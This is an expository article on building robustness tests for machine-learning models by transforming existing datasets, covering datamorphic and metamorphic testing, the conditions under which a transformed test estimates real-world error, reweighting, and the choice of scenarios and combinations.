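# Building robustness tests by transforming an existing dataset

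## What it means to build a test by transforming a dataset

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples held back from training. Those examples come from the same collection as the training data, so they mostly reflect conditions that made collection easy, such as clear weather, quiet rooms and carefully worded questions. To find out how the model performs with fog, background noise or hastily written questions, a tester can write a program that alters the existing examples, for instance by adding fog to photographs or rewording questions, and then run the model on the altered copies. Each copy can usually keep the correct answer already recorded for the original, so nobody has to label the new set. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, call this the transformational approach to constructing test datasets. They study how rewording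 a programming task affects large language models, but engineers in speech recognition, computer vision and software testing had used much the same method for years.

In an imaginary example, a classifier names the road sign in a photograph. It gets 950 of 1,000 photographs from clear days right, an accuracy of 95%. A program then adds fog to all 1,000, and the classifier gets 860 of the fogged copies right, or 86%. More testing on clear photographs would not have revealed this nine-point drop.

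### Why a clear-weather score is a poor guide to fog

If the test set contains no fog at all, this is obvious. It is less obvious, and nearly as true, for a test set that somebody sampled from ordinary driving with the occasional foggy day included. Let $p$ be the share of foggy photographs. The overall accuracy is then

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clear}} + p\,A_{\text{fog}}.$$

Suppose one photograph in 200 shows fog, so $p = 0.005$, and $A_{\text{clear}}$ is 95%. A classifier that reads signs as well in fog as in sunshine scores 95.0% overall, while one that gets every foggy photograph wrong scores 94.5%. With 1,000 photographs, that half-point difference is smaller than the standard error of the score, which is about 0.7 of a point. Scoring the foggy photographs separately does not help much, because there would be about five of them. To get 1,000, someone would have to gather and sort through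 some 200,000 photographs of ordinary driving.

Finding real fog to test in is slow. In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues worked on the perception system of an autonomous racing car, the software that finds objects in the camera's images. They say that real-world testing is expensive and time-consuming, and that the weather can't be scheduled. They add that recorded drives contain plenty of good weather and normal traffic, but far too little rare weather and far too few dangerous situations involving accidents. Testers shouldn't try to fix the shortage of accidents by collecting more of them.

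### The road-sign test in technical terms

A *scenario* is a condition under which a system operates, such as fog, a noisy room or a carelessly worded request. Paul and colleagues treat a scenario as a region of the model's input space. Driving in rain, for example, is the set of all road images in which it is raining. This is a useful way to think about scenarios, although in practice nobody can write down the boundary of that set.

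Each of the 1,000 clear photographs is a *source item*, an item from the original dataset, collected under normal conditions. The fog program is a *transformation function*. It takes a source item and some settings and produces a *transformed item*, here a fogged copy. One setting is the *severity*, which controls how strongly the transformation acts; for fog it might be the density. The figure of 860 therefore applies to only one density, and it would presumably be higher with thinner fog.

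To mark the classifier's answers on the fogged copies, the tester needs a *label rule*, which gives the correct answer to a transformed item from the correct answer to its source item. For fog, the rule keeps the label the same, since a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. If the function mirrors the photograph instead, a "turn left" arrow becomes a "turn right" arrow, so the label has to change too. A mirrored stop sign has backwards lettering and matches no sign on any road, so no label rule can make it a *valid item*, which is a transformed item that belongs to the task and whose assigned answer is correct.

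Fog also removes information from the photograph, and denser fog removes more. This makes the fog program a *corruption function*, which degrades an item so that the answer is recoverable only up to some strength. Past that point, the copy is a grey rectangle still labelled "stop", and the classifier's failure on it doesn't show a lack of robustness. A *semantics-preserving transformation* changes the form of an item but keeps all the information needed for the answer. For example, rewording "Which sign gives priority to oncoming traffic?" as "Oncoming traffic has priority at which sign?" removes no information, so a model that could answer the original should also be able to answer the new version.

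The distinction affects how a test is likely to go wrong. A corruption function may be applied at the wrong severity, so the tester needs some idea of how much fog a competent human could still see through. Rewording may accidentally change the meaning or produce poor English. Paul and colleagues repeat a remark from earlier work on attacks against models of program code that an image with added noise is still an image, but a valid sentence may become invalid after similar treatment. This is one reason methods from computer vision need adapting before they can be used on text.

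### Other ways to get foggy photographs

As an alternative to transforming clear photographs, Paul and colleagues describe the *profile-based* approach, which sorts a large body of real data by condition. The tester can filter the data for items that meet the condition, split the whole dataset into subsets in advance, or attach metadata to each item so that anyone can later extract the subset they need.

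*ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024), a benchmark for programs that write Java code, is an example of the metadata variant. It contains 12,864 programming tasks: 10,500 from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 1,306 from four textbooks and 1,058 from a tutorial website. Paul, Zhu and Bayley tagged the tasks with their source, topics and the complexity of the reference solution, among other things, and wrote filters that users can chain. For example, a user can select tasks about threads, narrow them to real-world questions, and then keep only those from after 2010. Using such subsets, they found that ChatGPT did worse as tasks grew more complex, and worst on advanced topics such as multi-threading and recursive methods.

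It is hard to see how a transformation could have done this job. No simple function turns a beginner's exercise on loops into a sensible multi-threading problem with a correct reference solution. But filtering has a weakness of its own, which is that the subsets differ in more than the condition of interest. Foggy photographs in a real collection probably come disproportionately from certain regions, seasons and hours of the morning, and the signs in them may be different signs. If the classifier does worse on them, fog is only one of the possible reasons. In the transformational approach the tester applies a function $f$ to every member of the original dataset $T$,

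$$T' = \{\, f(x) \mid x \in T \,\},$$

so every fogged photograph has a clear twin showing the same sign from the same spot, and whatever changes between the twins is due to $f$.

The other two methods are collecting new data and simulation, in which a computer program generates the whole scene. The four methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control over the condition |
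|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or tag real data | Low if a large collection exists; tagging takes labour | High | Weak: only conditions already in the data, mixed with other differences |
| Transform normal data | Low per item once the function works; most labels carry over | As good as the function | Strong: adjustable severity, and a clean twin for every item |
| Collect new data | High, with long waits and sometimes danger | Highest | Weak outdoors, better in a laboratory or on a test track |
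| Simulate | High to build, low per item afterwards | Limited by the simulator in every part of the scene | Very strong, including accidents and sequences of events |

Filtering is the better choice when real data are plentiful and the scenarios differ in what the items are about, as with the Java tasks. When the condition is rare, filtering leaves too few items, and Paul and colleagues say the transformational approach then becomes necessary. "Necessary" is a little strong, since simulation is another option, but transformation is the obvious first thing to try when the condition acts on the surface of an item and a simple program can imitate it.

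Simulation is preferable when the condition changes what happens as well as how the scene looks. In real fog, drivers slow down and switch on their lights, and when a car brakes affects the next image its camera records. Adding fog to a still photograph doesn't capture these effects. Collecting new data is still worth the expense when a great deal depends on the exact number, for instance before a company lets cars drive themselves through a foggy region. Even a small real sample can help check whether the cheaper methods lead to the same conclusions.

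### Seeds, datamorphisms and metamorphisms

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) formalized the approach in *Datamorphic Testing*, and much of the later work from Oxford Brookes University, where most of them worked, uses their vocabulary. They call source items *seeds*, transformed items *mutants*, and transformation functions *datamorphisms*. A datamorphic test framework is a triple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{M} \rangle$ of a finite set of seeds, a finite set of datamorphisms and a finite set of metamorphisms.

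First the datamorphisms. Write $X$ for the set of possible inputs and $L$ for the possible settings. A datamorphism is a mapping

$$\varphi : X^k \times L \to X$$

together with an *applicability condition*, which specifies the inputs and settings for which $\varphi$ delivers a usable result. For fog, $k$ is 1, $L$ holds the densities, and the condition might demand an outdoor scene. The definition also allows functions of several inputs. With $k = 2$, for example, a tester can take two inputs that a classifier puts in different classes, compute their midpoint, see which class the midpoint falls in, and repeat until the boundary between the classes lies within a small interval.

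A *metamorphic relation* is a required relation between a program's outputs on related inputs, which a tester can check without knowing the correct output. The standard illustration is the sine function: whenever $x + y = \pi$, the program must return the same value for $x$ and for $y$. To use this on a sine routine one need not know the sine of anything. One does need pairs of inputs that add up to $\pi$, and for more complicated relations finding suitable inputs can be a real search problem. A *metamorphism* avoids the search, because it is a metamorphic relation in which a datamorphism produces the related input. In the sine example the datamorphism is $\varphi(x) = \pi - x$, and the metamorphism reads $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. For face recognition, Zhu and colleagues give

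$$\text{FaceOf}(x) = \text{FaceOf}(\text{AddGlasses}(x)).$$

If the software identifies a person in a photograph, it should identify the same person after AddGlasses draws glasses on the face. Likewise, if it identifies a road sign, it should identify the same sign after AddFog adds fog to the image.

Satisfying the equation proves very little. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a "no entry" sign in both the clear photograph and the fogged one satisfies it, and a program that answers "stop" to every picture satisfies it for every pair. A violation does prove that at least one of the two answers is wrong, assuming the fogged copy is valid. The advantage of the equation is that the seeds need no labels. With labels, as in the road-sign test, one can apply the label rule and count correct answers. Because the correct answer is the same for both members of a pair, a fall in that count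 from 950 to 860 means that at least 90 pairs violate the equation.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of an automatic passport gate at an airport, which compares a fresh camera image with the photograph stored in the passport. They first list the operating conditions and class no glasses, no makeup and a recent passport photograph as normal. They would collect seeds for these conditions directly, covering different ethnic backgrounds, ages and genders. Glasses, makeup, a new hair colour, an outdated passport photograph, dust on the lens and an odd camera angle count as abnormal, and each is a candidate for a datamorphism. If nobody can write a workable function for an abnormal condition, they reclassify it as normal and collect seeds for it. "Normal" therefore includes both frequent conditions and those for which seeds had to be collected. This makes the category untidy, but it ensures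 that no condition is dropped merely because it is hard to imitate.

The report first calls adding glasses inapplicable at passport control, since travellers there have to remove anything that obscures the face, but a few pages later it lists glasses among the gate's abnormal conditions. Either position is defensible (people do forget to take their glasses off), but a tester has to choose one because the correct output depends on it. If the gate is supposed to recognise a traveller in glasses, the equation still applies. If it is supposed to ask the traveller to remove them, the correct output for every mutant is a refusal, and a system that satisfies the equation is broken. The tester can't settle this by inspecting the images, because the picture with glasses is the same in both cases.

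### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Paul and colleagues cite an international standard that defines the robustness of an AI system as its ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so researchers have split the problem by where the circumstances come from. *Operational robustness* means maintaining performance when conditions vary naturally, such as through rain, dust or different phrasing. *Adversarial robustness* means maintaining performance while someone is trying to make the model fail.

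The same alteration can serve in either kind of test, but the tester chooses it differently. For example, one attack that Paul and colleagues describe ranks the words of a text by how much each contributes to the model's prediction, then replaces the most influential ones with synonyms, one after another, to lower the model's confidence. In an operational test, somebody fixes the replacement procedure beforehand, without looking at how any particular model responds, and every model gets the same reworded texts. The attack also has to search for its changes, which can take many queries, whereas each fogged road sign needed only one. An early attack on image classifiers that used only the model's decisions needed millions of queries per picture to find changes as small as those from methods with full access to the model.

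The results also mean different things. A score of 86% in fog is a rate over photographs that nobody selected for being hard. It is not evidence that the classifier would withstand an attacker, who might still defeat it on all 1,000 photographs with a few well-placed stickers. A classifier that failed under every such attack could still perform excellently in natural fog.

Some of the datamorphic strategies that Zhu and colleagues propose do not fall clearly on the operational side of this line, because they use the program's outputs to decide which datamorphism to apply next, and to which item, as in the midpoint search. This is an efficient way to find failures. But once the model's behaviour has influenced the choice of items, the share of failures among them no longer estimates how often the model fails in the scenario.

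### Where the method comes from

The idea of deriving new tests from old ones by a known relation comes from ordinary software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers pay attention to test cases that expose an error but generally do nothing more with those that pass. They proposed deriving new tests from the passing ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points $x$ and $y$ in a network. On a large network, the answer is hard to verify. But if the links work in both directions and the program reports a distance $p$ from $x$ to $y$, it has a bug if it reports a different distance from $y$ to $x$. It also has a bug if, for any point $v$ along the reported path, the distances it reports from $x$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $y$ don't add up to $p$.

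In that setting the related input serves only to expose a fault. The reversed query does not represent a difficult condition in which people use route finders, and a single violation is enough reason for the programmer to re-examine the code. Shan and Zhu's *data mutation testing* of 2009, as Zhu and colleagues recount it, had a similar purpose. It was meant for software with structurally complicated inputs and supplied the scheme of known seeds and a set of operators that turn them into mutants. Shan and Zhu tried it on a modelling tool. Zhu later combined the two methods by using the mutation operators to derive metamorphic relations, and the 2018 framework extends the combination to machine learning, with an experiment on four face-recognition systems.

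Speech researchers had meanwhile begun transforming datasets to measure recognition performance. Around 2000 the Aurora working group, which dealt with speech recognition over telephone networks, was building test sets by mixing noise into clean recordings. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) set out the procedure for a task with a 5,000-word vocabulary, based on a database of *Wall Street Journal* speech. The experimenter takes recorded noise from a car, a restaurant, a street, an airport or a train station, or the babble of many voices, scales it to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, which serves as the severity level, and adds it to the clean speech.

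Mixing speech and noise this way can produce combinations that don't occur in real life. At a ratio of 20 decibels, the speech is a hundred times as powerful as the noise, which doesn't happen in a busy cafeteria. But the Aurora series also included Aurora 3, whose noise Droppo and Deng (2002) describe as realistic, while they describe the noise in Aurora 2 as synthetic. *Evaluation of SPLICE*, their paper, tested a method for removing noise on both tasks, which consist of spoken digits.

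Computer vision adopted the practice on a large scale somewhat later. DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing the neural networks that steer self-driving cars, applied nine image transformations, including fog and rain, to road scenes and checked the networks' outputs with metamorphic relations. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a public benchmark of photographs corrupted in many ways at five levels of severity. Researchers in code generation have since applied the approach to text. Paul and colleagues mention a study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot whose researchers reworded task descriptions partly by translating them from English into French and back.

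## What must be true for a transformed test to be informative

The road-sign classifier got 86% of the fogged photographs right. A company that wants to put it in cars needs a different number, namely how often it will misread signs in real fog. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true error is the average loss over the images that cameras would record in real fog:

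$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real fog}}\big[\ell(h(x),\,y)\big].$$

The test measures the average loss over source items after the fog program $f$ has altered each image and the label rule $r$ has supplied each answer:

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(h(f(x)),\,r(y))\big].$$

In the example, $M$ is about 14%, with a standard error of 1.1 points because the set has only 1,000 photographs. A larger set would shrink the standard error but would not bring $M$ closer to $R$.

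Realistic pictures are not enough to close that gap. Paul and colleagues call a set of mutants valid if every one of them lies inside the scenario, and they concede that this is hard to prove. Even a set proven valid could consist of 1,000 flawless foggy pictures of the same stop sign, and the score on it would be a poor estimate of $R$. In their face-recognition experiment, Zhu and colleagues ask separately whether the edited faces are valid test cases and whether the results from testing on them are valid.

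### Six conditions

Apart from sampling error, $M$ equals $R$ if six conditions hold.

*The function applies to the item.* Adding fog to a photograph taken inside a tunnel produces a scene that hardly ever occurs, and the classifier's mistakes on it count towards $M$ but not $R$. Similarly, a program that replaces words with synonyms works on most questions, but not on "How many letters are there in the word 'large'?", because replacing "large" with "big" changes the answer from five to three.

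*The label rule is right.* Rotating a photograph by a few degrees imitates a tilted camera and leaves the label unchanged, but rotating it by 90 degrees can turn a "turn right" arrow into a "straight ahead" arrow. To find a safe range, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases*, started with a wide range of settings, sampled from it at random, looked at the resulting pictures and narrowed the range until the pictures kept their meaning. Some rules are harder to check by eye. Zhu and colleagues used 13 face-editing operators and required every edited face to score at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to the original. That requirement is reasonable for an operator that adds a fringe. But another operator turns a woman's face into a man's, and a border officer might well decide that the two pictures show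 different people.

*The function changes the input in the same way the condition does.* Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A program that mixes the same amount of grey into every pixel therefore makes near signs too hard to read, or distant ones too easy, or both. The program's settings also matter. If real fog is mostly thin and the program produces only thick fog, $M$ will be too high even if each picture perfectly imitates some foggy day.

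*The condition leaves the mix of content unchanged.* *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that identifies fish in underwater video. If it learned from footage of the Mediterranean, it will most likely fail in the Indian Ocean, where related fish can look quite different. Tinting the Mediterranean footage to match the water of the Indian Ocean would not change the fish in it. The source set must also have a representative mix of content. Seeds chosen to cover many kinds of traveller, as for the passport gate, are good for finding failures, but the proportions of each kind will usually differ from those in an airport queue.

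*The source items have correct labels and are free of the condition.* If 20 of the 1,000 clear photographs carry the wrong label, the label rule copies all 20 mistakes to the fogged set. If some of the "clear" photographs already show mist, the added fog makes them denser than intended. The mist also lowers the score on the supposedly clear set, so the drop between the two scores could be too large or too small.

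*Nobody chose the items or transformation functions by looking at the tested model's errors.* Merlo and colleagues rotated images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, until the network's answer went from right to wrong, and kept only the images it got wrong. This suited their aim of comparing the network's internal activity on such images with its activity on ordinary ones, but it makes the error rate on the resulting set 100% by construction. Their conclusion that metamorphic test cases are "very aggressive tests" therefore applies to the rotated images they kept after discarding those the network could handle.

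A transformed test can also overstate a model's robustness, which is easier to overlook than understating it. Zhu and colleagues allow testers to draw seeds from the model's training data. Training has already reduced the model's errors on those items, so the model will probably make fewer errors on fogged copies of them than on fogged copies of new photographs.

### How far apart the two errors can be

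Most of these conditions fail a little in practice, so it would be useful to know how much harm a small failure can do. This requires a way to measure how different two collections are. Take any yes-or-no question about an item, such as "Is the sign more than 50 metres away?", and compare the share of yes answers in the two collections. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference that any such question could give. It is also the smallest share of one collection that somebody would have to replace to give it the same make-up as the other. It is 0 if the make-up is identical and 1 if no item could come from both. In symbols, for distributions $P$ and $Q$,

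$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of items.

If $g$ is any quantity between 0 and 1, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most this distance. The difference between the averages is

$$\sum_z \big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)\,g(z) \;\le \sum_{z:\,P(z)>Q(z)} \big(P(z)-Q(z)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms, and replacing $g$ by 1 in the positive ones, can only raise the sum. The resulting sum is the difference for the question "Is this item more common under $P$ than under $Q$?", so no other question gives a larger difference. The same argument with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged covers the other direction.

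We can now get from $M$ to $R$ by changing one thing at a time. An item's *content* is everything about the scene except the fog, including which sign it shows.

1. Correct the labels. Let $\eta$ be the share of transformed items whose assigned answer is wrong. The loss changes only on those items, and by at most 1, so the average moves by at most $\eta$.
2. Keep the same scenes, but replace each artificially fogged picture with one that a camera would have taken of that scene in real fog. The average moves by at most $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{render}}$, the distance between the artificial and the real foggy pictures of the source scenes.
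3. Keep the fog real, but replace the source set's mix of scenes with the mix found in real foggy driving. The average moves by at most $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{content}}$, the distance between the two mixes.

Adding up the three steps gives

$$|M - R| \;\le\; \eta + \mathrm{TV}_{\text{render}} + \mathrm{TV}_{\text{content}}.$$

Photographs that were already misty before the transformation add to the rendering term. Tunnel photographs add to the content term, because tunnels make up some share of the source set but almost none of foggy driving.

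This is a variant of a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). They bound a classifier's error on one kind of data by the sum of its error on another kind, the distance between the two kinds of input, and the difference between the two ways of labelling. Their distance is twice the total variation as defined above. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, gives the bound without the factor of two, and the derivation above shows that this smaller version is enough. Splitting the distance into rendering and content helps a tester because different work reduces each part.

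The bound is a weak guarantee. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, the rendering distance is 0.05 and the content distance is 0.20. Then $M$ and $R$ may differ by up to 27 points, so a measured error of 14% is compatible with any true error from 0 to 41%. Even a rendering distance of 0.05 is optimistic. If the fog program smooths away the fine speckle that a real camera produces, checking for speckle in the grey areas separates artificial from real pictures almost perfectly. The rendering distance is then close to 1 and the bound rules out nothing, although speckle may have little effect on the classifier's predictions.

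Ben-David and colleagues similarly object that total variation takes the worst case over all possible sets of inputs and can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary data. Mohri points out in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* that, for right-or-wrong scoring, the actual gap depends on only one set, the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The gap is the difference in how common those inputs are in the two collections.

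Ben-David and colleagues propose an alternative distance that considers only sets on which two classifiers of a given type could disagree. A tester can estimate it by training a classifier to tell unlabelled items of the two collections apart, which makes it a useful check on realism. But it doesn't guarantee much here, because their bound also adds the combined error of the best single classifier for both collections and an allowance for sampling. With 1,000 photographs from each collection and 95% confidence, the allowance alone is 0.55 for classifiers with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1, and the VC dimension of neural networks is vastly higher.

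A tester can reach the worst case exactly by selecting the items that the model gets wrong. Suppose the tester keeps only the 140 fogged photographs that the classifier misread. The error is 100% on the kept set and 14% on the full set, a gap of 86 points. The total variation distance between the two sets is also 0.86, because 86% of the full set is missing from the kept set. Other mismatches of the same size usually change the measured error much less, because they have no particular connection with the model's errors.

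### Distant signs, near signs and reweighting

Now suppose that the fog program is perfect and every label is right, and only the content differs. The numbers are again imaginary. Of the 1,000 source photographs, 400 show a distant sign and 600 a near one. In fog the classifier reads 296 of the distant signs (74%) and 564 of the near ones (94%), which makes 860. But suppose real fog is most common on winding valley roads, where the driver doesn't see a sign until the car is close to it, so that only 20% of the signs photographed in real fog are distant. The accuracy there is

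$$0.2 \times 74\% + 0.8 \times 94\% = 90\%.$$

The test gave 86% and overstated the error by four points. Inspecting the pictures would not have revealed this, because nothing is wrong with any of them.

The content distance in this example is 0.20, so the bound allows a gap of 20 points. With two groups, the gap is always the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in accuracy. The classifier's accuracy differs by 20 points between distant and near signs, so the actual gap is only 0.20 × 20 = 4 points. Having the wrong proportion of red and blue cars in the background of the source set would presumably do no harm.

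*Reweighting* corrects the mismatch by counting some items more than others. Each group's weight is its share in real foggy driving divided by its share in the source set. Distant signs get a weight of $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, and near signs get $0.8/0.6 = 4/3$. The classifier made 104 errors on distant signs and 36 on near ones. After weighting, the total is $52 + 48 = 100$ errors per 1,000, or 10%, which is the true error rate.

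To do this, the tester needs to know what share of the signs in real fog are distant, which is 20% here. Unlabelled foggy photographs are enough to estimate that share, because someone only has to judge how far away each sign is. With 200 photographs, the standard error of the share is about three points, which adds only about half a point of uncertainty to the accuracy. The tester could also label those 200 photographs and test the classifier on them directly. The standard error would then be about two points, compared with about one for the reweighted score, but the direct test wouldn't rely on any assumption about the fog program.

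*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) sets out what is required to reweight labelled data from one source so that it predicts a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from another. Users write *slicing functions*, short programs that sort items by a yes-or-no property, such as whether a review contains the word "not". The method computes weights from these properties because weights based on raw pixels or text tend to be very unstable.

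The weights must account for every property that both affects the model's performance and changes in frequency. If foggy drives also happen mostly before dawn, and the tester weights by distance alone, the estimate ignores the effect of darkness. Properties that change in frequency without affecting performance are best left out. Suppose all the source photographs date from June and all the foggy ones from November. Weighting by month would give every source photograph a weight of zero, although the month itself does not affect how well anyone reads a sign.

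Each group in the real data must also appear in the source set. If the source set has no night-time photographs, weighting can't make up for their absence. If a group is present but rare, the score can depend heavily on a few answers. For example, if 10 of the 1,000 source photographs showed distant signs, but half of the photographs taken in real fog did, each of the 10 would have a weight of 50, and a single answer would move the score by five points.

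In their best experimental results, Chen and colleagues cut the estimation error to a third of that of standard weighting methods when the slices captured the whole change, and to half when the slices were noisy and incomplete. These results depended on users having a good idea of what would change.

Reweighting can't replace the fog program, because none of the clear photographs contains fog and no set of weights can make them resemble foggy driving. Once the program has added fog, weights can correct the proportions of different kinds of picture, but they can't correct faults in the fog itself. If the program makes distant signs too easy to read, the reweighted score will still contain that error.

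### Claims that need fewer conditions

The discussion so far has assumed that testers want to use a transformed test to estimate an error rate in real fog. That is about the most demanding use of such a test, and testers often have more modest goals.

| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The classifier misreads this fogged picture | For this one picture, the function applies and the assigned answer is right |
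| The classifier can fail in real fog | The same, and real fog could produce this picture |
| This fog program costs model A more accuracy than model B on these photographs | The function applies and the answers are right throughout; the source photographs are clear; nobody chose them by either model's errors |
| Model A makes more errors than model B in real fog | The same, and any faults in rendering or content are too small to reverse the order |
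| The classifier gets 14% of signs wrong in real fog | All six conditions, to within the precision claimed |

One image is enough to show that a failure exists. It doesn't matter how the tester found it, and searching for the model's errors is the sensible way to look. The images that Merlo and colleagues kept are good for this purpose. If a rotated image still plainly shows a shirt and the network classifies it as something else, the network has made a mistake, however many other rotated shirts it got right.

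The fog doesn't need to be realistic if the claim is only about how sensitive two models are to a particular fog-generating program. Some comparisons of sensitivity don't need correct answers either. Paul and colleagues reword a programming task in small steps and find how far the wording can move before a language model writes a different program. They need a way to tell the two programs apart, but they don't need to judge whether either is correct. They ranked four language models this way. The reworded task must still require the same program, because otherwise a change in the output would be the right response.

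A fault in the test often affects two models roughly equally, but when it doesn't, the test can rank them in a different order from the real condition. Suppose a second classifier reads 84% of distant signs and 89% of near signs in fog. On the source set, where 40% of signs are distant, it scores 87% and beats the first classifier's 86%. On real foggy roads, where 20% are distant, it scores 88% and loses to the first classifier's 90%. A tester who doesn't know the real proportions should compare the models on distant and near signs separately. If one model is better on both, it will rank higher whatever the proportions are.

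## Choosing the conditions to test, the source items and the combinations

A program that adds fog covers only one condition. Driving also involves rain, low sun, dirt on the camera and signs half hidden by branches, and some of these occur together. Before writing more functions, a tester has to decide which conditions matter, which source items to transform, and how many combinations to try.

### Listing the operating conditions

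As in the passport-gate example, Zhu and colleagues collect items for normal conditions and use functions to imitate abnormal ones. If no function can imitate a condition, they move it to the normal list. A function may be a new program, an existing application or a person with an image editor. The tester must also write a label rule for each condition left on the abnormal list, stating how the correct output changes.

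Most conditions at the gate affect either the camera image or the passport photograph, so the function should alter only the affected image. The table adds plausible functions to the analysis.

| Condition | List | How to get the items |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic background, age, gender | Normal | Collect photographs of many kinds of traveller |
| Dust on the lens | Abnormal | Draw specks and smears on the camera image |
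| Makeup, new hair colour | Abnormal | Edit the face in the camera image |
| Outdated passport photograph | Abnormal | Make the face in the passport image younger |
| Camera at an odd angle | Abnormal, then normal if the editing fails | Photograph volunteers from that angle |

The condition in the last row may have to move to a different list. A photograph taken from the front doesn't show the side of the face, so a function would have to generate it. If the tester has no program that does this convincingly, somebody has to take new photographs. If that costs too much, the tester should at least record the condition as untested.

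### Where the list comes from

Paul and colleagues distinguish three ways of finding scenarios. The *functional* approach starts from what the system has to do and where. For the sign classifier, this means going through road types, weather, times of day and kinds of sign. The passport analysis is functional too. The weakness of the functional approach is that somebody has to think of each condition.

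In the *fault-based* approach, the tester looks for what can go wrong in the system and in the surroundings that supply its input. Following the image from the sign to the classifier, the tester might list faded paint, a dirty lens, poor focus, sensor noise and detail lost in compression. This turns up conditions that are rarely in a list of requirements, but it tends to miss those in which nothing is broken, such as low sun. Paul and colleagues put ImageNet-C in this category, although it also contains fog and snow, so the boundary between the categories is loose.

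In the *error-based* approach, the tester looks for what the items that the model got wrong have in common. If 30 of the 50 clear photographs that the classifier misread show a sign in the shade of a tree, shade becomes a scenario to test. Paul and colleagues give the example of the work on the autonomous racing car, in which the researchers also used the scenarios they found to improve the model. The approach can only find conditions that already occur in the data. Because the scenarios come from one model's errors, using them to compare that model with another is unfair to it. A sensible order is to use requirements and faults before the first test, and errors afterwards.

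### Selecting the source items

A fog program cannot add a kind of sign that the source set lacks. Zhu and colleagues recommend a deliberately varied set of faces for the passport gate, but in their own experiment they drew 200 photographs of different people at random from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 images. A random draw reproduces whatever imbalance the collection has. If 3% of the people in it were over 70, a draw of 200 would contain about six of them, too few to show whether glasses cause more trouble in that group.

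Quotas avoid this. Suppose the tester distinguishes five ethnic backgrounds, four age groups and two genders, and picks five people for each of the 40 combinations. Five people are too few to score a combination separately, but the whole set contains 40 people of each background, 50 of each age group and 100 of each gender. Even with 40 people, the standard error of an accuracy near 86% is 5.5 points, so the test would reveal only large differences between backgrounds. Quotas also change the proportions of the groups, so an overall error rate needs the same reweighting as for the near and distant signs.

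The difficulty of the source items also matters. Paul and colleagues found that language models tolerated less rewording when the programming task was complex or its topic advanced. A source set of beginners' exercises would therefore make the models look more robust than they are. Some collections already have suitable labels. CoderEval, for example, sorts programming tasks into six levels by how much a function depends on its surrounding code.

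A test can keep only the source items that react to the transformation. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Bench-C, a test for models that answer questions about images. Its developers gathered 4,000 items from six multiple-choice benchmarks, balanced across benchmarks and task types. They then kept items whose answers varied as the corruption grew stronger and which also added variety in images and text. This makes the test efficient for studying how answers change, because items with stable answers contribute little. But removing those items means that the share of changed answers among the rest overstates how often corruption changes an answer in the original pool.

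In the face-recognition experiments, Zhu and colleagues compared each edited photograph with its own original. The two share the same lighting, pose and expression, so they are easier to match than two photographs taken on different days, which is what the gate has to match. CelebA has 20 photographs of each person, so a tester could edit one and compare it with another.

A gate that accepts everybody would pass any test in which both pictures show the same person. The source items must therefore include pairs of different people, which the gate should refuse. *Morphy* (Zhu, Bayley and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that draws such pairs at random and applies the same edits to them. Random pairs are probably still too easy, since someone travelling on a borrowed passport would choose one whose owner looks like them.

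### Counting the combinations

A traveller can wear glasses and makeup at once, so the tester may want to apply several functions to one photograph. Applying one function to a source item produces a *first-order* item, applying a function to a first-order item produces a *second-order* item, and so on. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues used 200 source items and 13 face-editing functions, which give the following numbers.

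| Transformed items in the test | Per source item | For 200 source items |
|---|---|---|
| Every function alone | 13 | 2,600 |
| Every pair of functions, in one order | 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 | 15,600 |
| Every pair of functions, in both orders | 13 × 12 = 156 | 31,200 |
| Every non-empty set of functions, in one order | 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 | 1,638,200 |

Zhu and colleagues ran the 2,600 items. All the counts assume that each function has one severity. With five severities, each pair has 25 versions, so the 15,600 items become 390,000.

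A test set is *first-order complete* if it contains every source item and every first-order item, and *second-order complete* if it also contains every second-order item. Zhu and colleagues count items made by applying the same function twice, such as adding fog to fog, as second-order. This gives 13 × 13 = 169 second-order items per source item, or 33,800 altogether.

The 2018 report on datamorphic testing also defines *k-way coverage*, which can need far fewer items. For 2-way coverage, each source item and each ordered pair of functions needs a transformed item on which the two functions acted in that order, even if other functions acted before, between or after them. For pairs of different functions, two transformed items per source item are enough, one made by applying all 13 functions to the source item in some order and the other by applying them to it in reverse order. That makes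 400 items instead of 31,200. But each is a face with all 13 edits, including black, blond and brown hair, so if the software fails to recognise it, nobody can tell which edits were responsible.

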